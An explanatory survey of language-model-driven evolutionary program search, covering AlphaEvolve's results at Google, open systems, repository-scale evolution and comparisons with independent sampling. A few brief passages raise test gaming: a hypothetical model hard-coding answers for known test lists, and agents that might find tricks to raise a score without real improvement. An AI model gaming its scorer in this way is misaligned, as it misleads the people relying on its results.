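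MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind. The user chooses a few features of a program and divides each into ranges, which together form a grid. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. Each new program belongs to one cell. It enters that cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there, which it replaces. If the score measures speed, a slow program can therefore survive as long as it is the fastest in its cell.

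Suppose the shop with the slow sorting function had used a grid with two cells, one for short programs and one for long ones. Bubble sort and the two methods based on price boxes are short, so they would compete for the same cell. Candidate F, which loses repeated prices, would win it with a time of 2 milliseconds. Candidate D, a merge sort, is longer and would hold the other cell with a time of 33 milliseconds. The run would still return F, because no test would include a repeated price. If the shop then added such a test and rescored the stored programs, F would fail and the search could continue from D. But candidate E, the correct version of F's method, would be gone, because a grid preserves variety only in the features chosen for it, and E and F are both short.

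Variety has a second use when a language model writes the candidates, because the stored programs serve as examples in its prompts. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved the one they cared about most. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, and including them in prompts leads the model to write more varied candidates.

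None of their tests removed the islands or the grid alone, so they don't show how much either contributes. Ai and colleagues ran a closer test by starting EvoTrias from one initial approach instead of four. The average score fell by 7.7% on the signal-filtering task and by 1.4% on a problem about packing circles into a square. The signal-filtering results also varied much more from run to run. This is modest evidence because each setting had only three runs, and it supports varied starting points more directly than islands or grids.

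### What AlphaEvolve achieved at Google

The best-known results come from Google's own systems. Google itself reported them, in the white paper by Novikov and colleagues and in Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

One task was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if most of its processors are idle, so a bad assignment leaves resources stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that scores each machine for a waiting job:

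score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the same fraction for memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score. If the job would take half of each resource, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory, the score is about −9, mostly because *m*/*c* is 8. The function therefore gives low scores to machines where the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle.

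AlphaEvolve's scorer was a simulator that used past records of Google's workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the new function on held-out recent workloads, where it beat the one in use. Google deployed it in all its data centres and reports that it recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year.

In a second task, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a low-level routine for specialised chips, that multiplies large matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel divides each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the size. Google collected matrix shapes from real use, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training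 time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken engineers several months, according to the white paper, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement.

In both tasks, Google limited the evolved code to choosing among valid options. The scheduler chooses only among machines that can run the job, and the kernel gives the right answer with any tile size. A bad candidate could waste resources but couldn't produce a wrong result, which removed the easiest route to GenProg-style failures. Google had less protection when AlphaEvolve edited compiler output for FlashAttention, a routine used in most current language models. The scorer compared each candidate's results with the original's on random inputs, and human experts checked the final version. The edits made the main part of the routine run 32% faster.

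AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips by removing unnecessary bits. Google planned to include the change in an upcoming chip, but other design tools found the same improvement later in the process, so AlphaEvolve's contribution here was probably small.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual way takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Methods that need fewer than 49 already existed, but programmers can't apply those repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, where the saving matters.

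AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, and the winning program resulted from 15 successive changes. The scorer ran each candidate from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The second measurement allowed the search to reward partial progress. A program that reached 49 on most attempts scored better than one that reached it once, even though neither had reached 48.

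Novikov and colleagues improved on the best known multiplication method for 14 matrix sizes in total. They also tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beating it in about 20%. They published these results, so anyone can check that the multiplication methods work. Outsiders can't check the data-centre and training figures this way, though Google's decision to keep using the scheduling function suggests it is no worse than the old one.

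### The Google Cloud product and the open systems

When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it planned to give selected academics early access. Google Cloud now offers it to businesses for use on their own data and algorithms. Customers still mark the code that may change. By default the model receives only the marked code, but Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends including the surrounding program for complex tasks. Customers can also choose several models and set the share of requests each one receives. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends three levels of tests, from whether a candidate runs to how well it performs.

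AlphaEvolve is closed, so other developers have built similar open systems. OpenEvolve, by Asankhaya Sharma, is the closest to AlphaEvolve. It has islands, a MAP-Elites archive and prompts that combine a parent with inspirations. Researchers often use it as a baseline or build their own systems on it.

ShinkaEvolve is designed to get good results from fewer samples. According to *AgenticEvolve*, ShinkaEvolve changes how the search picks parents, rejects candidates that aren't novel enough, and adjusts its choice of language model during the run.

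CodeEvolve evolves prompts alongside programs, which is optional in AlphaEvolve. Each of its islands has a population of prompts and one of programs. A prompt's fitness is the score of the best program the model has written from it, so one excellent program can make up for many bad ones. When the best score stops rising, CodeEvolve shifts effort from refining its best programs to new prompts. Assumpção and colleagues matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems, some of them with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They couldn't run AlphaEvolve, so the comparison doesn't control for computing budget or the number of attempts behind each published result.

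In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) identify two practical problems with all such systems: model calls are expensive, and results vary widely between repeated runs. Their system, built on OpenEvolve, prompts the model for several distinct candidates in one reply, which spreads the cost of a long prompt across them. The number of candidates starts at five, rises if three rounds in a row add nothing to the archive, and falls if all three add something.

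In most of these systems, the model cannot run the candidates it writes. *AgenticEvolve* assigns a coding agent to each island and lets it run up to ten of its own experiments before submitting a candidate. With each of three language models, this produced better programs for bin packing and a factory scheduling task than either OpenEvolve or an otherwise identical version without experiments.

### Evolving a whole repository

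AlphaEvolve typically works on a single file, though a user can mark code in several places and Google DeepMind's announcement says it can "evolve entire codebases". Someone has to know in advance which code is worth changing. Several newer systems leave that decision to coding agents.

SATLUTION, a system from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, evolves SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and works out whether any combination of true and false values for its variables makes the whole formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs and software. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest. The agents could combine ideas from all five and edit any part of the repository, including the files that control how it compiles. A cycle went as follows:

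1. A planning agent studied earlier changes and their results, and wrote a plan for the next version.
2. A coding agent edited the repository, compiled it and fixed any errors.
3. The scorer compiled the new solver and ran it on 115 simple formulas to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. The scorer ran it on harder formulas with known answers. If the solver called a formula satisfiable, the scorer checked the values it gave. If the solver called it unsatisfiable, a separate program checked its proof.
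5. A solver that passed these checks ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. This took about an hour on 800 computing nodes.
6. If the new solver beat the current champion, it became the new champion.

SATLUTION's search is close to a (1+1) loop, the smallest kind of evolutionary search, which compares one new candidate per round with the current best program and keeps the better of the two. SATLUTION has no islands or grid to maintain variety, although the five original solvers gave it some at the start.

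After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues compared the evolved solvers with the winners of the 2025 competition on formulas not used in the search. Their three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, against 334 for the gold medallist and 331 for the runner-up. These numbers come from their own runs; in the competition, the same two winners solved 327 and 321. Both winners did better in the new runs, probably because of different hardware, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the comparison much.

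The search also depended on a lot of human work. People wrote the scorer and a set of rules about correctness, record-keeping and known bad ideas, which the agents then extended. In an early trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Even with the rules, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 were much worse than earlier versions.

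The fitness function changed what kind of solver evolved. When the feedback emphasised the number of formulas solved, the agents mostly improved performance on unsatisfiable formulas. After 33 cycles, Yu and colleagues added the competition's own score, an average running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, and the agents then focused on satisfiable ones. They had withheld this score because they feared the agents would find tricks to raise it without making the solver better in general.

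Other repository-scale systems work on even larger programs. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) describes a system that evolves ABC, a chip-design tool with millions of lines of code. Different agents work on different parts of ABC, and the scorer mathematically proves that each circuit it produces does the same job as the original. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) applies the approach to the chip designs themselves. It also describes EvoGit, in which many agents work on a codebase and coordinate only through its version history.

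SAT solvers and circuits suit this method unusually well because a scorer can check an answer independently of the program that produced it. Most codebases have only a test suite, and GenProg produced bad patches that passed such tests.

Ai and colleagues applied EvoTrias to OR-Tools, Google's library for problems such as scheduling and routing. The library has about 680,000 lines of code, far too many for one prompt. They gave EvoTrias a general objective and did not mark a region for it to change. For each candidate, a coding agent read parts of the repository, chose which functions to edit and submitted a patch. A separate controller stored the results and picked the parents. The fitness function scored each patched solver by comparing its performance with the original's on problems from an annual contest.

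After 50 candidates, the solver scored 13.2% above the original on 300 problems and 16.9% above it on a subset of 60. Without the controller, the same agent improved its own patch for 50 rounds and gained 4.6% and 2.2%, respectively. So the controller seems to help, even with a capable agent. The gains may not fully carry over to other problems, because the search scored its candidates on these same problems.

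As the systems have moved from functions to repositories, the candidates have become larger and fewer:

| System | What it can change | Who writes a candidate | Candidates per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function of up to 20 lines | One model call | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked code, up to hundreds of lines | One model call | Thousands or more |
| SATLUTION | A repository with tens of thousands of lines | A planning agent and a coding agent | About 70 |
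| EvoTrias on OR-Tools | A repository with 680,000 lines | A coding agent | 50 |

An agent does much of the trial and error itself before it submits anything, so selection acts on a few finished attempts. It is still unclear whether this is a better use of money. On two small problems, Ai and colleagues gave three systems based on single model calls the same number of tokens (the units in which providers charge for text) as EvoTrias. Those systems could try two to three times as many candidates and still scored lower, but the closest came within 1% of EvoTrias's score on both problems.

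## How do a language model's edits differ from random mutations?

GenProg uses tests to influence where it edits a program, but it chooses the edit itself at random. It could make the same edits whether the user wanted to fix a bug or speed up the program. A language model can use the task description, the parent's code and the scores of earlier attempts to tailor its edits towards a higher score.

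| | Random edits in genetic improvement | Edits by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the search edits | Statements, lines or instructions, usually through a patch | A marked block, a whole file or a repository |
| Where new code comes from | Mostly the program itself | The model's training, plus whatever the prompt contains |
| Does the objective affect the edit? | No, only selection uses the score | Yes, if the prompt states the goal or shows earlier scores |
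| Cost of writing a candidate | Almost nothing | At least one model call, often thousands of tokens |
| Variety | High, though many edits don't compile | Usually lower, and very dependent on the prompt and the model |
| How the search accepts a candidate | It compiles the candidate, runs the tests and compares scores | The same way, sometimes with a model's grade added |

A search that uses random edits spends nearly all its computing time on scoring. Sartaj, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-Based Software Engineering and AI Foundation Models* that a search may have to score tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates, and that a scorer that takes a minute for each one gets through only 1,440 a day. Using a language model to make the edits adds the cost of model calls. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, a typical run of 100 rounds used about 1.7 million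 tokens of prompts and 535,000 tokens of replies, or roughly 17,000 tokens in and 5,000 out for each candidate. The model's edits therefore have to be a good deal better than random ones to justify the added cost.

### Putting the goal into the prompt

Kang and Yoo (2023), in *Towards Objective-Tailored Genetic Improvement Through Large Language Models*, argued that the edits used in genetic improvement were poorly suited to some of its goals. Researchers used GenProg's insertions, deletions and swaps whether they wanted to speed up a program, shrink it or repair it. Custom edits for each goal were hard to write because most ways of changing code at random produce something that doesn't compile. With a language model, researchers can instead describe the goal in ordinary words.

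One demonstration used two deliberately bad functions for computing Fibonacci numbers, one slow and one wasteful of memory. A comment above the slow function described it as time-inefficient, a second comment below it introduced a time-efficient version, and an OpenAI model continued the file from there. The original's running time grew exponentially with the input, while the model's version needed only one pass through a loop. For the other function, similar comments about memory led the model to write a version that stores two numbers instead of the whole sequence. Rearranging a function's own statements is unlikely to produce either improvement.

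Every programming course teaches this exercise, as Kang and Yoo acknowledged, so the model's training data certainly contained solutions. They also ran no search. They claimed that each method needs the other, because the model can direct its edits toward a goal but makes mistakes, and the scorer catches at least those it measures.

### Early trials on real programs

Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) compared a language model's edits with random ones in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*. They used Gin, a toolkit for genetic improvement of Java programs, on the video library JCodec, and edited only the methods where JCodec spends most of its time. One kind of random edit inserted a `break`, `continue` or `return`, and another copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements. For the language model's edits, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a block of code and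 asked for five different implementations, and Gin used the first.

They generated 1,000 edits of each kind and ran the unit tests. Separately, they ran ten local searches of 99 edits for each kind and recorded the largest reduction in running time.

| Edit | Passing patches | Distinct passing patches | Best saving in local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert `break`, `continue` or `return` | 166 | 161 | 313 ms |
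| Copy, delete, replace or swap | 91 | 80 | 508 ms |
| Model, medium prompt | 292 | 154 | 395 ms |
| Model, detailed prompt | 230 | 110 | 316 ms |

The model's edits passed the tests up to 75% more often than the insertions. But the model repeated itself so much that, after duplicates were removed, it had slightly fewer passing patches than the insertions did, as the third column shows. A third prompt, which asked for the code without giving any other information, produced nothing that Gin could parse in this first experiment.

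In the local searches, the model found more patches that saved time: 164 and 196 with the two prompts, against 136 and 71 for the random edits. The largest saving still came from random copying, deleting and swapping, at 508 against the model's 395. That is one extreme value from ten short searches on one program, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

The experiment mainly measured whether a 2023 model could write plausible Java, not whether it could direct its edits toward faster code. The medium prompt asked for different implementations and did not mention speed. The detailed prompt added one earlier patch that had made JCodec faster, and it produced the most improvements, though not the biggest.

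Later models and setups did better. Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Based Mutations in Genetic Improvement*, extended the work to three models and five projects, and the OpenAI model's edits passed the tests 77% of the time. This time, simpler prompts beat prompts with more context and examples. Wang, Hanna and Petke, in *Large Language Model based Code Completion is an Effective Genetic Improvement Mutation*, hid a piece of the code and had the model fill the gap. On four of five projects, this gave a larger best speed-up than asking the model for a replacement. Mixing these edits with traditional ones gave inconsistent results, which is a little disappointing, since a mixture was the obvious way to get both plausible code and variety.

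### Edits that change nothing

A model asked for an edit can also return the same code. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues, 2025) describes PatchCat, a classifier that sorts patches into 18 types. Of 3,232 patches that three models wrote for five projects, PatchCat classified 2,711 (84%) as "no change". It was meant to identify such patches with little computation, so that the test run could be skipped.

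The 84% labeled "no change" includes suggestions that contained no code at all, which made up about 37% of all suggestions. Roughly half of all suggestions were therefore real code that did nothing new. PatchCat also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 66% of a sample from data it hadn't seen, although it did better on the "no change" type.

Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?*, applied the same 18 types to newer systems. They took 216 pull requests (changes proposed to a software project) in which coding agents such as Devin, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code had tried to improve performance, and split them into 1,254 edits. None fell under "no change", but this isn't directly comparable with PatchCat's 84%, because the researchers had first filtered out every edit that couldn't plausibly affect performance.

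The most common type of edit was a changed name, at 37%, and most of those came from Devin replacing an imported library with a faster one. GenProg could not have made that edit, because the new library wasn't already in the program. It is unclear how many of the changes helped, since only about a quarter of the 1,254 edits came from pull requests that the projects had merged.

### A model left to mutate by itself

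Programs in an evolutionary run may lack variety because the model keeps writing similar ones or because selection keeps choosing similar ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) separated these causes in *Mutation Without Variation* by removing selection. They gave a model a small program with an instruction to vary it and repeated this for 300 steps, using every valid output as the next parent. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a toy language with a few actions, directions and conditions.

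Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct structures. A structure is what remains of a program after blanking out its particular actions, directions and conditions. Across 150 chains of the model's edits, using 50 differently worded prompts, the median chain visited about 10 structures. A traditional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143. In many chains the model kept turning `LEFT` into `RIGHT` within the same few structures, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs indefinitely.

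The wording of the prompt strongly affected the variety of programs. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, about as many as the random operator reached, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. Models differed just as widely. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures. Each combination of model and prompt ran only once, so the ranking of models is uncertain, and a toy language may exaggerate the effect. Still, the loss of variety happened without any selection, so the archive isn't necessarily the cause when it happens in a real run.

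### What 121 evolutionary runs changed

Pelleriti and colleagues studied complete searches, including selection. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers four open systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five models and 16 tasks. They used a language model to sort more than 10,000 edits into nine types: tuning constants, making local refinements, introducing a new core algorithm, adding a component, improving efficiency, fixing bugs, removing code, tidying up, and adding or dropping an outside library. The model's labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 200 edits. Two-thirds of all the edits had more than one label.

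The most frequent type of edit was tuning, which changes a number and leaves the algorithm alone, such as setting a cooling rate to 0.99988 instead of 0.99992. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. Compared with other edits, the odds of an improvement were about 1.6 times as high for efficiency edits and for new core algorithms, and 3.6 times as high for changes of library. The library figure is the least reliable of the three because it comes from 104 edits and library changes were the only type on which the labelling model and the human didn't agree well.

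The models also kept restoring code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that the same lineage had deleted earlier, typically five rounds before. One run deleted and restored a cooling rate of 0.99992 twice. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues call the returning lines "byte-identical", but they explain in their appendix that the 30% also includes lines that came back with different numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, so the strictly identical share must be smaller. Some of the identical lines may be ones like a lone closing bracket, which almost any edit can delete and add. The format of the edits also mattered on one task, where lines that came back with different numbers made up 20% of a model's code changes when it wrote edits to the parent, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

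If so much of the effort goes into tuning, an ordinary tuning method might do the same job with fewer resources. Bayesian optimisation, for example, tries a few settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses that model to choose the next setting. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of various runs and had a language model pick out up to eight adjustable constants in each. They then used Bayesian optimisation to tune only those constants, with 24 scored trials per program. The score improved for 22 of the programs.

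They also compared 15 of these tuned programs with the best program from the full evolutionary run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, the full run's best program scored 0.521 and the tuned mid-run program scored 0.886.

So on these mathematical problems, one model call and 24 optimiser trials could have achieved much of what the later rounds did. The evolutionary search still contributed by writing the program that the optimiser tuned, but the result suggests stopping the search earlier and tuning afterwards. Comparing systems by their final scores also becomes harder, since a system can win because its program happened to expose more useful constants. The finding may not extend to competitive programming, where some gains in the search's own score vanished on private tests.

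### How much of the biology survives?

Biologists call mutation undirected because an organism's needs don't influence which mutations occur. A drought, for example, doesn't make mutations for drought resistance more likely. Random program edits are close to undirected, but a model's edits clearly aren't. With undirected variation, a population can't keep getting better at something without selection. It might if a model writes the variants, so an experimenter has to run the model without selection to find out whether the model is responsible for an improvement.

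Directed edits also make different failures likely. If the shop's prompt had included its five test lists, a model could have written a function that recognises those lists and prints stored answers, all in a single reply. A random edit would almost never produce such a function.

The analogy with biological evolution fits inheritance better, since a child program normally keeps much of its parent's code. The model writes the rest, and it can write the same code more than once. A deleted line can return because the model tends to write it, or because an older program in the prompt still contains it. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 record-setting programs and reran the exact prompt behind each one ten times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, yet the median replay got 76% of the original's score. Some of that score presumably came from the parent's code, which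 was in the prompt, but evidently many different children could have served in place of the original.

A coding agent's edits are even less like random mutations, because the agent can test and repair a candidate before submitting it. All the candidate's descendants then inherit those repairs. This is closer to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life, than to Darwin's.

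Of the parallels with biological evolution, recombination is the loosest. GenProg imitated it fairly literally by crossing pairs of variants. A language model that is shown a parent program and several others as inspiration may combine them, borrow an idea without copying a line, or ignore all but one. It can also add code that isn't in any program in the population. In one ShinkaEvolve run, the model replaced a three-line placeholder with a 127-line program built on the numerical libraries JAX and Optax. This is probably more like bacteria picking up genes from unrelated species than like sexual reproduction.

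Software, like living things, tolerates many random changes. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues copied, deleted and swapped random pieces of 22 programs, in both source code and compiled instructions, changing only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still compiled and passed every test. The researchers call this share mutational robustness, and they call edits that leave the test results unchanged neutral. They cite estimates that about 16% of mutations in fruit flies and 30% in hominids are effectively neutral. These estimates exclude mutations that don't change what the gene produces.

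Poor tests can inflate these survival rates. When Schulte and colleagues checked only that a bubble sort compiled and didn't crash, 84.8% of its variants survived. An image-handling program survived 90.4% of edits to its compiled instructions, probably because it had only ten tests. The source-code figures are also odd, because seven of the programs have a survival rate of exactly 33.3%, which is what one would get if one of the three kinds of edit always passed and the other two always failed.

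The sorting programs are a better basis for the claim. Their tests covered every instruction, and 26.7% of the edits were still neutral. The researchers read 35 surviving variants of bubble sort and found that all sorted correctly. Many printed different spacing, changed an internal value that nothing used afterwards, or did some work twice. A program can be written correctly in many ways. Quicksort, for instance, splits a list in two and can sort either part first. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the test with a different tool and another language, and also concluded that robustness is an inherent property of software.

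Biologists think neutral mutations help evolution because they let a population drift to genotypes from which further mutations can produce improvements. To try a version of this idea in software, Schulte and colleagues planted a bug in each of 11 programs, hid the test that would reveal it, and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. For 8 of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed the hidden test, although the variants had not been selected for passing it.

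A language-model search benefits less than a random-mutation search from neutral edits, which leave a program's fitness unchanged. If the loop keeps a child only when it beats its parent, it discards every neutral edit. An archive could keep them, but when the model returns a copy of the parent's code, storing it gives the search no new starting point.

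## Does selection beat asking the model again from scratch?

If someone asks a language model for the same program a thousand times, the best answer is usually much better than the typical one. An evolutionary run also makes many attempts and reports the best, so a high final score doesn't prove that selecting good programs as parents improved the result. The natural control is independent sampling, in which the experimenter repeatedly sends the model only the task description, scores every program with the same scorer and keeps the best. If evolutionary search can't beat this with the same amount of compute, its archive and its choice of parents have added nothing.

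Most comparisons give both methods the same number of candidates, but an evolved candidate uses more tokens because its prompt also contains earlier programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task, compared with 4,100 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

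OpenEvolve uses an average of 23,000 tokens per evolved candidate, so a run of 200 candidates uses about 4.6 million. If an independent sample takes 5,000 tokens, the same total would produce 920 samples. Comparing 200 candidates with 200 samples therefore gives independent sampling less than a quarter of the tokens that evolution gets. If one sample in 500 is good enough, 200 samples have a 33% chance of including one, and 920 have an 84% chance.

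Tokens aren't always the right unit of comparison either. When scoring a candidate takes far more computation than generating it, as it can in AlphaEvolve, the total computation depends mainly on the number of candidates. Providers also usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. Most of the tokens in evolutionary search are input, so its disadvantage is probably smaller in money than in tokens.

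### The comparison at equal tokens

Oved and colleagues used the logs of 600 runs by OpenEvolve and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each system ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, using gpt-5-mini. Three tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to a language model (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers (Cloudcast) and ordering database transactions. The other two were packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn triangle problem, which involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For the control, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

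With equal tokens, and with programs that scored well without doing the task excluded, evolution led sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and system. Sampling led by 1% on one pair, which is within the margin of error. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem.

These leads would probably grow with a larger budget. The comparison stopped when the 8,000 samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task, and used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution's best scores were still rising at that point, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on four of the tasks. Doubling the number of samples for the last time added at most 1.4% on those four, though it still added 3.6% on Cloudcast.

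Oved and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that evolution's advantage is "often an accounting artifact". With invalid programs removed, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs even at equal numbers of candidates. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of tokens instead cut the average lead only from 8.5% to 6.9%. Sampling did well mainly because it found good programs early on four of the five tasks, and the extra attempts added little.

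A 4% lead is huge for someone trying to break the record on the circle problem. The record sum of radii is about 2.636, so 4% is about 0.1, while AlphaEvolve's packing and the best ones since differ by about 0.0001. Sampling is enough for someone who just wants a decent packing.

The size of the lead also depends on the model. Oved and colleagues repeated the two geometric tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows evolution's lead when both methods use the same number of tokens, as a range across the three systems.

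| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | – |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | – | 15 to 25% |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | – | 53 to 59% |
| PRISM | under 1% | – | 6 to 15% |

The results for the first two models suggest that whether evolution helps depends on the task. The third model, Gemini, doesn't fit that pattern, because evolution barely helped on Cloudcast with gpt-5-mini but gave by far the largest lead in the table with Gemini. The "12 of 15" result therefore applies only to gpt-5-mini on five tasks.

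### Simple searches against elaborate ones

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods at equal cost, spending $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also attempted. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the problems, tied on two and lost on five.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested a method between independent sampling and evolution. The model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random few of those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, and writes another batch. This method beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied on two. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the in-between method 0.0365, which equals AlphaEvolve's published result. So on the task where Oved and colleagues found the clearest benefit from evolution,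 seeing earlier programs may matter more than seeing the best ones. However, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so any single result may be due to luck.

The simple methods did better on some tasks than others. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two, while the in-between method did so in six. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the best $20 search found 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve had found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

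Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, all three methods reached 0.3521, the same as AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that keeps selection and removes everything else. In each round the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. This is a (1+1) loop with many children per round. The control edits the *original* program every time, so both methods start from working code and have prompts of roughly similar length. Comparing them by number of model replies is therefore fairer than it would be if the control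 sampled from scratch.

On circle packing, only the versions that carried the best program forward reached the top score. One of them found a slightly better packing than AlphaEvolve's in under five hours, using a small open model on eight GPUs. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, selection and asking again from scratch did equally well, and both fell short of AlphaEvolve. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, but the best known sets may contain numbers in the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed that program, added a hint and switched to another model, the best score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

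They also tested many additions to their method on a third problem, Erdős's minimum overlap problem. These included keeping several top programs as parents, adding dissimilar ones, running separate subpopulations and showing the model each program's output. None gave a significant improvement, and most lowered the score.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with far more data in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tested 30 search set-ups with four models on three problems, using over 3.1 million model replies. No set-up was reliably better than always editing the current best program, and the full OpenEvolve recipe, with its islands and MAP-Elites, came last. These results make the more elaborate parts of these systems hard to justify as a default, but the study didn't include independent sampling, so it can't show whether selection is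 worth having at all.

### When inherited progress pays

Suppose a good program needs three separate ideas, and the model has a 1 in 50 chance (an invented figure) of finding each one in any attempt. Independent sampling produces all three in the same program once in 125,000 attempts. If each idea raises the score by itself, selection can preserve each one while the model searches for the next, so evolution needs about 150 attempts in all. At the tokens per attempt used earlier, evolution takes about 3.5 million tokens and sampling takes 625 million. If the task needs only one idea, both methods take about 50 attempts, and evolution uses more than four times as many tokens as sampling.

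So evolution is worth using when a good program takes several steps to reach, the score rises at each step, and an edit usually preserves the earlier gains. The Heilbronn problem seems to meet these conditions, since Oved and colleagues found that editing a good program kept improving it. Sampling does better than my invented odds suggest when the ideas tend to occur together in the model's training data, because the model can then write them all at once. Some of what a lineage accumulates is just better constants, and the tuning test on the EvoTrace runs showed that an ordinary optimiser can often find these with less compute.

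*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared evolution with independent sampling on the more practical problem of dividing a mobile network transmitter's capacity among services as signal conditions change. (O-RAN is an open design for mobile networks.) Four services had guaranteed speeds, but the transmitter could never meet all four guarantees at once, so the program had to choose among them. Each method had ten runs of 64 candidate programs. Independent sampling wrote all 64 from scratch, while evolution wrote 16 from scratch and then made 12 rounds of four edits to programs drawn from the top four.

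Independent sampling gained little after the first draws, while evolution kept improving. On 200 held-out simulations, sampling averaged 0.158 and evolution 0.327. On a scale where 0% is a simple fixed rule and 100% is a policy that always has access to the current signal, sampling reached 16.3% and evolution 32.1%. A handwritten rule reached 58.9%, and evolution starting from that rule reached 64.9%.

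Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari gave each method the same number of candidates, so evolution probably used more tokens. The flat curve suggests extra samples wouldn't have closed the gap, though a rare lucky sample could have. In a simpler version with two services, none of 144 programs each written in one attempt beat the best fixed split of the capacity, but an evolved program did.

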